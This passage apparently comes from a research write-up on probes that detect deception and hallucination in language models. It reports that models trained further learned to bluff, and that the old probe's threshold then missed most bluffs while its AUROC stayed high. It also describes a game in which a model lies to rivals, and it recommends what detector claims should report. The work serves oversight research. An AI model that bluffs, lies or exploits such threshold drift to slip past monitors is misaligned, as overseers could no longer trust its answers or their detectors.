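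Before this training, the researchers had fitted a probe to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, and they left it unchanged afterwards. In ten models that had learned to bluff, its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, but at its original threshold it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. The scores of these puzzles had moved towards "derivable", as the models' answers had. The AUROC stayed high because most of the scores were still below those of the derivable puzzles. Someone who looked only at the AUROC would have concluded that the probe worked as well as before, but a monitor using the old threshold would have missed most of the bluffs.

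Fitting a new probe after training isn't always safer than keeping the old one. Jayabahu compared a new probe with an unchanged one in the game where a model should tell allies the truth and lie to rivals. With one version of the prompt, both probes were perfect on conversations with allies. When the same conversations were with rivals instead, the unchanged probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080. So after further training, a developer needs new labelled examples to check both the ranking and the threshold, including some where the truth and the rewarded answer differ.

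### What a published claim should state

*Mycelium* recommends that comparisons of detectors report where the labels came from, how the researchers calibrated the scores and how they combined scores for parts of an answer. To judge a claim about fidelity, a reader also needs to know several other things. A published claim should state:

- what the hidden state is supposed to represent, and for which task
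- who or what labelled the examples, and how often the labels are wrong
- whether the tested model wrote the answers itself, and what share of them were hallucinations
- which model, layer and tokens the probe used, how the researchers chose them, and how many alternatives they tried
- how well a classifier using only the text, and a probe on an observer model, do on the same answers
- the threshold and how the researchers chose it, with the recall, false positive rate, precision and calibration error
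- separate results for each task and kind of error, and for data unlike the training data
- whether anyone has trained the model further since fitting the probe, and whether the probe's score was part of that training
- the results of interventions, with random changes for comparison, if the claim is that the model uses the information
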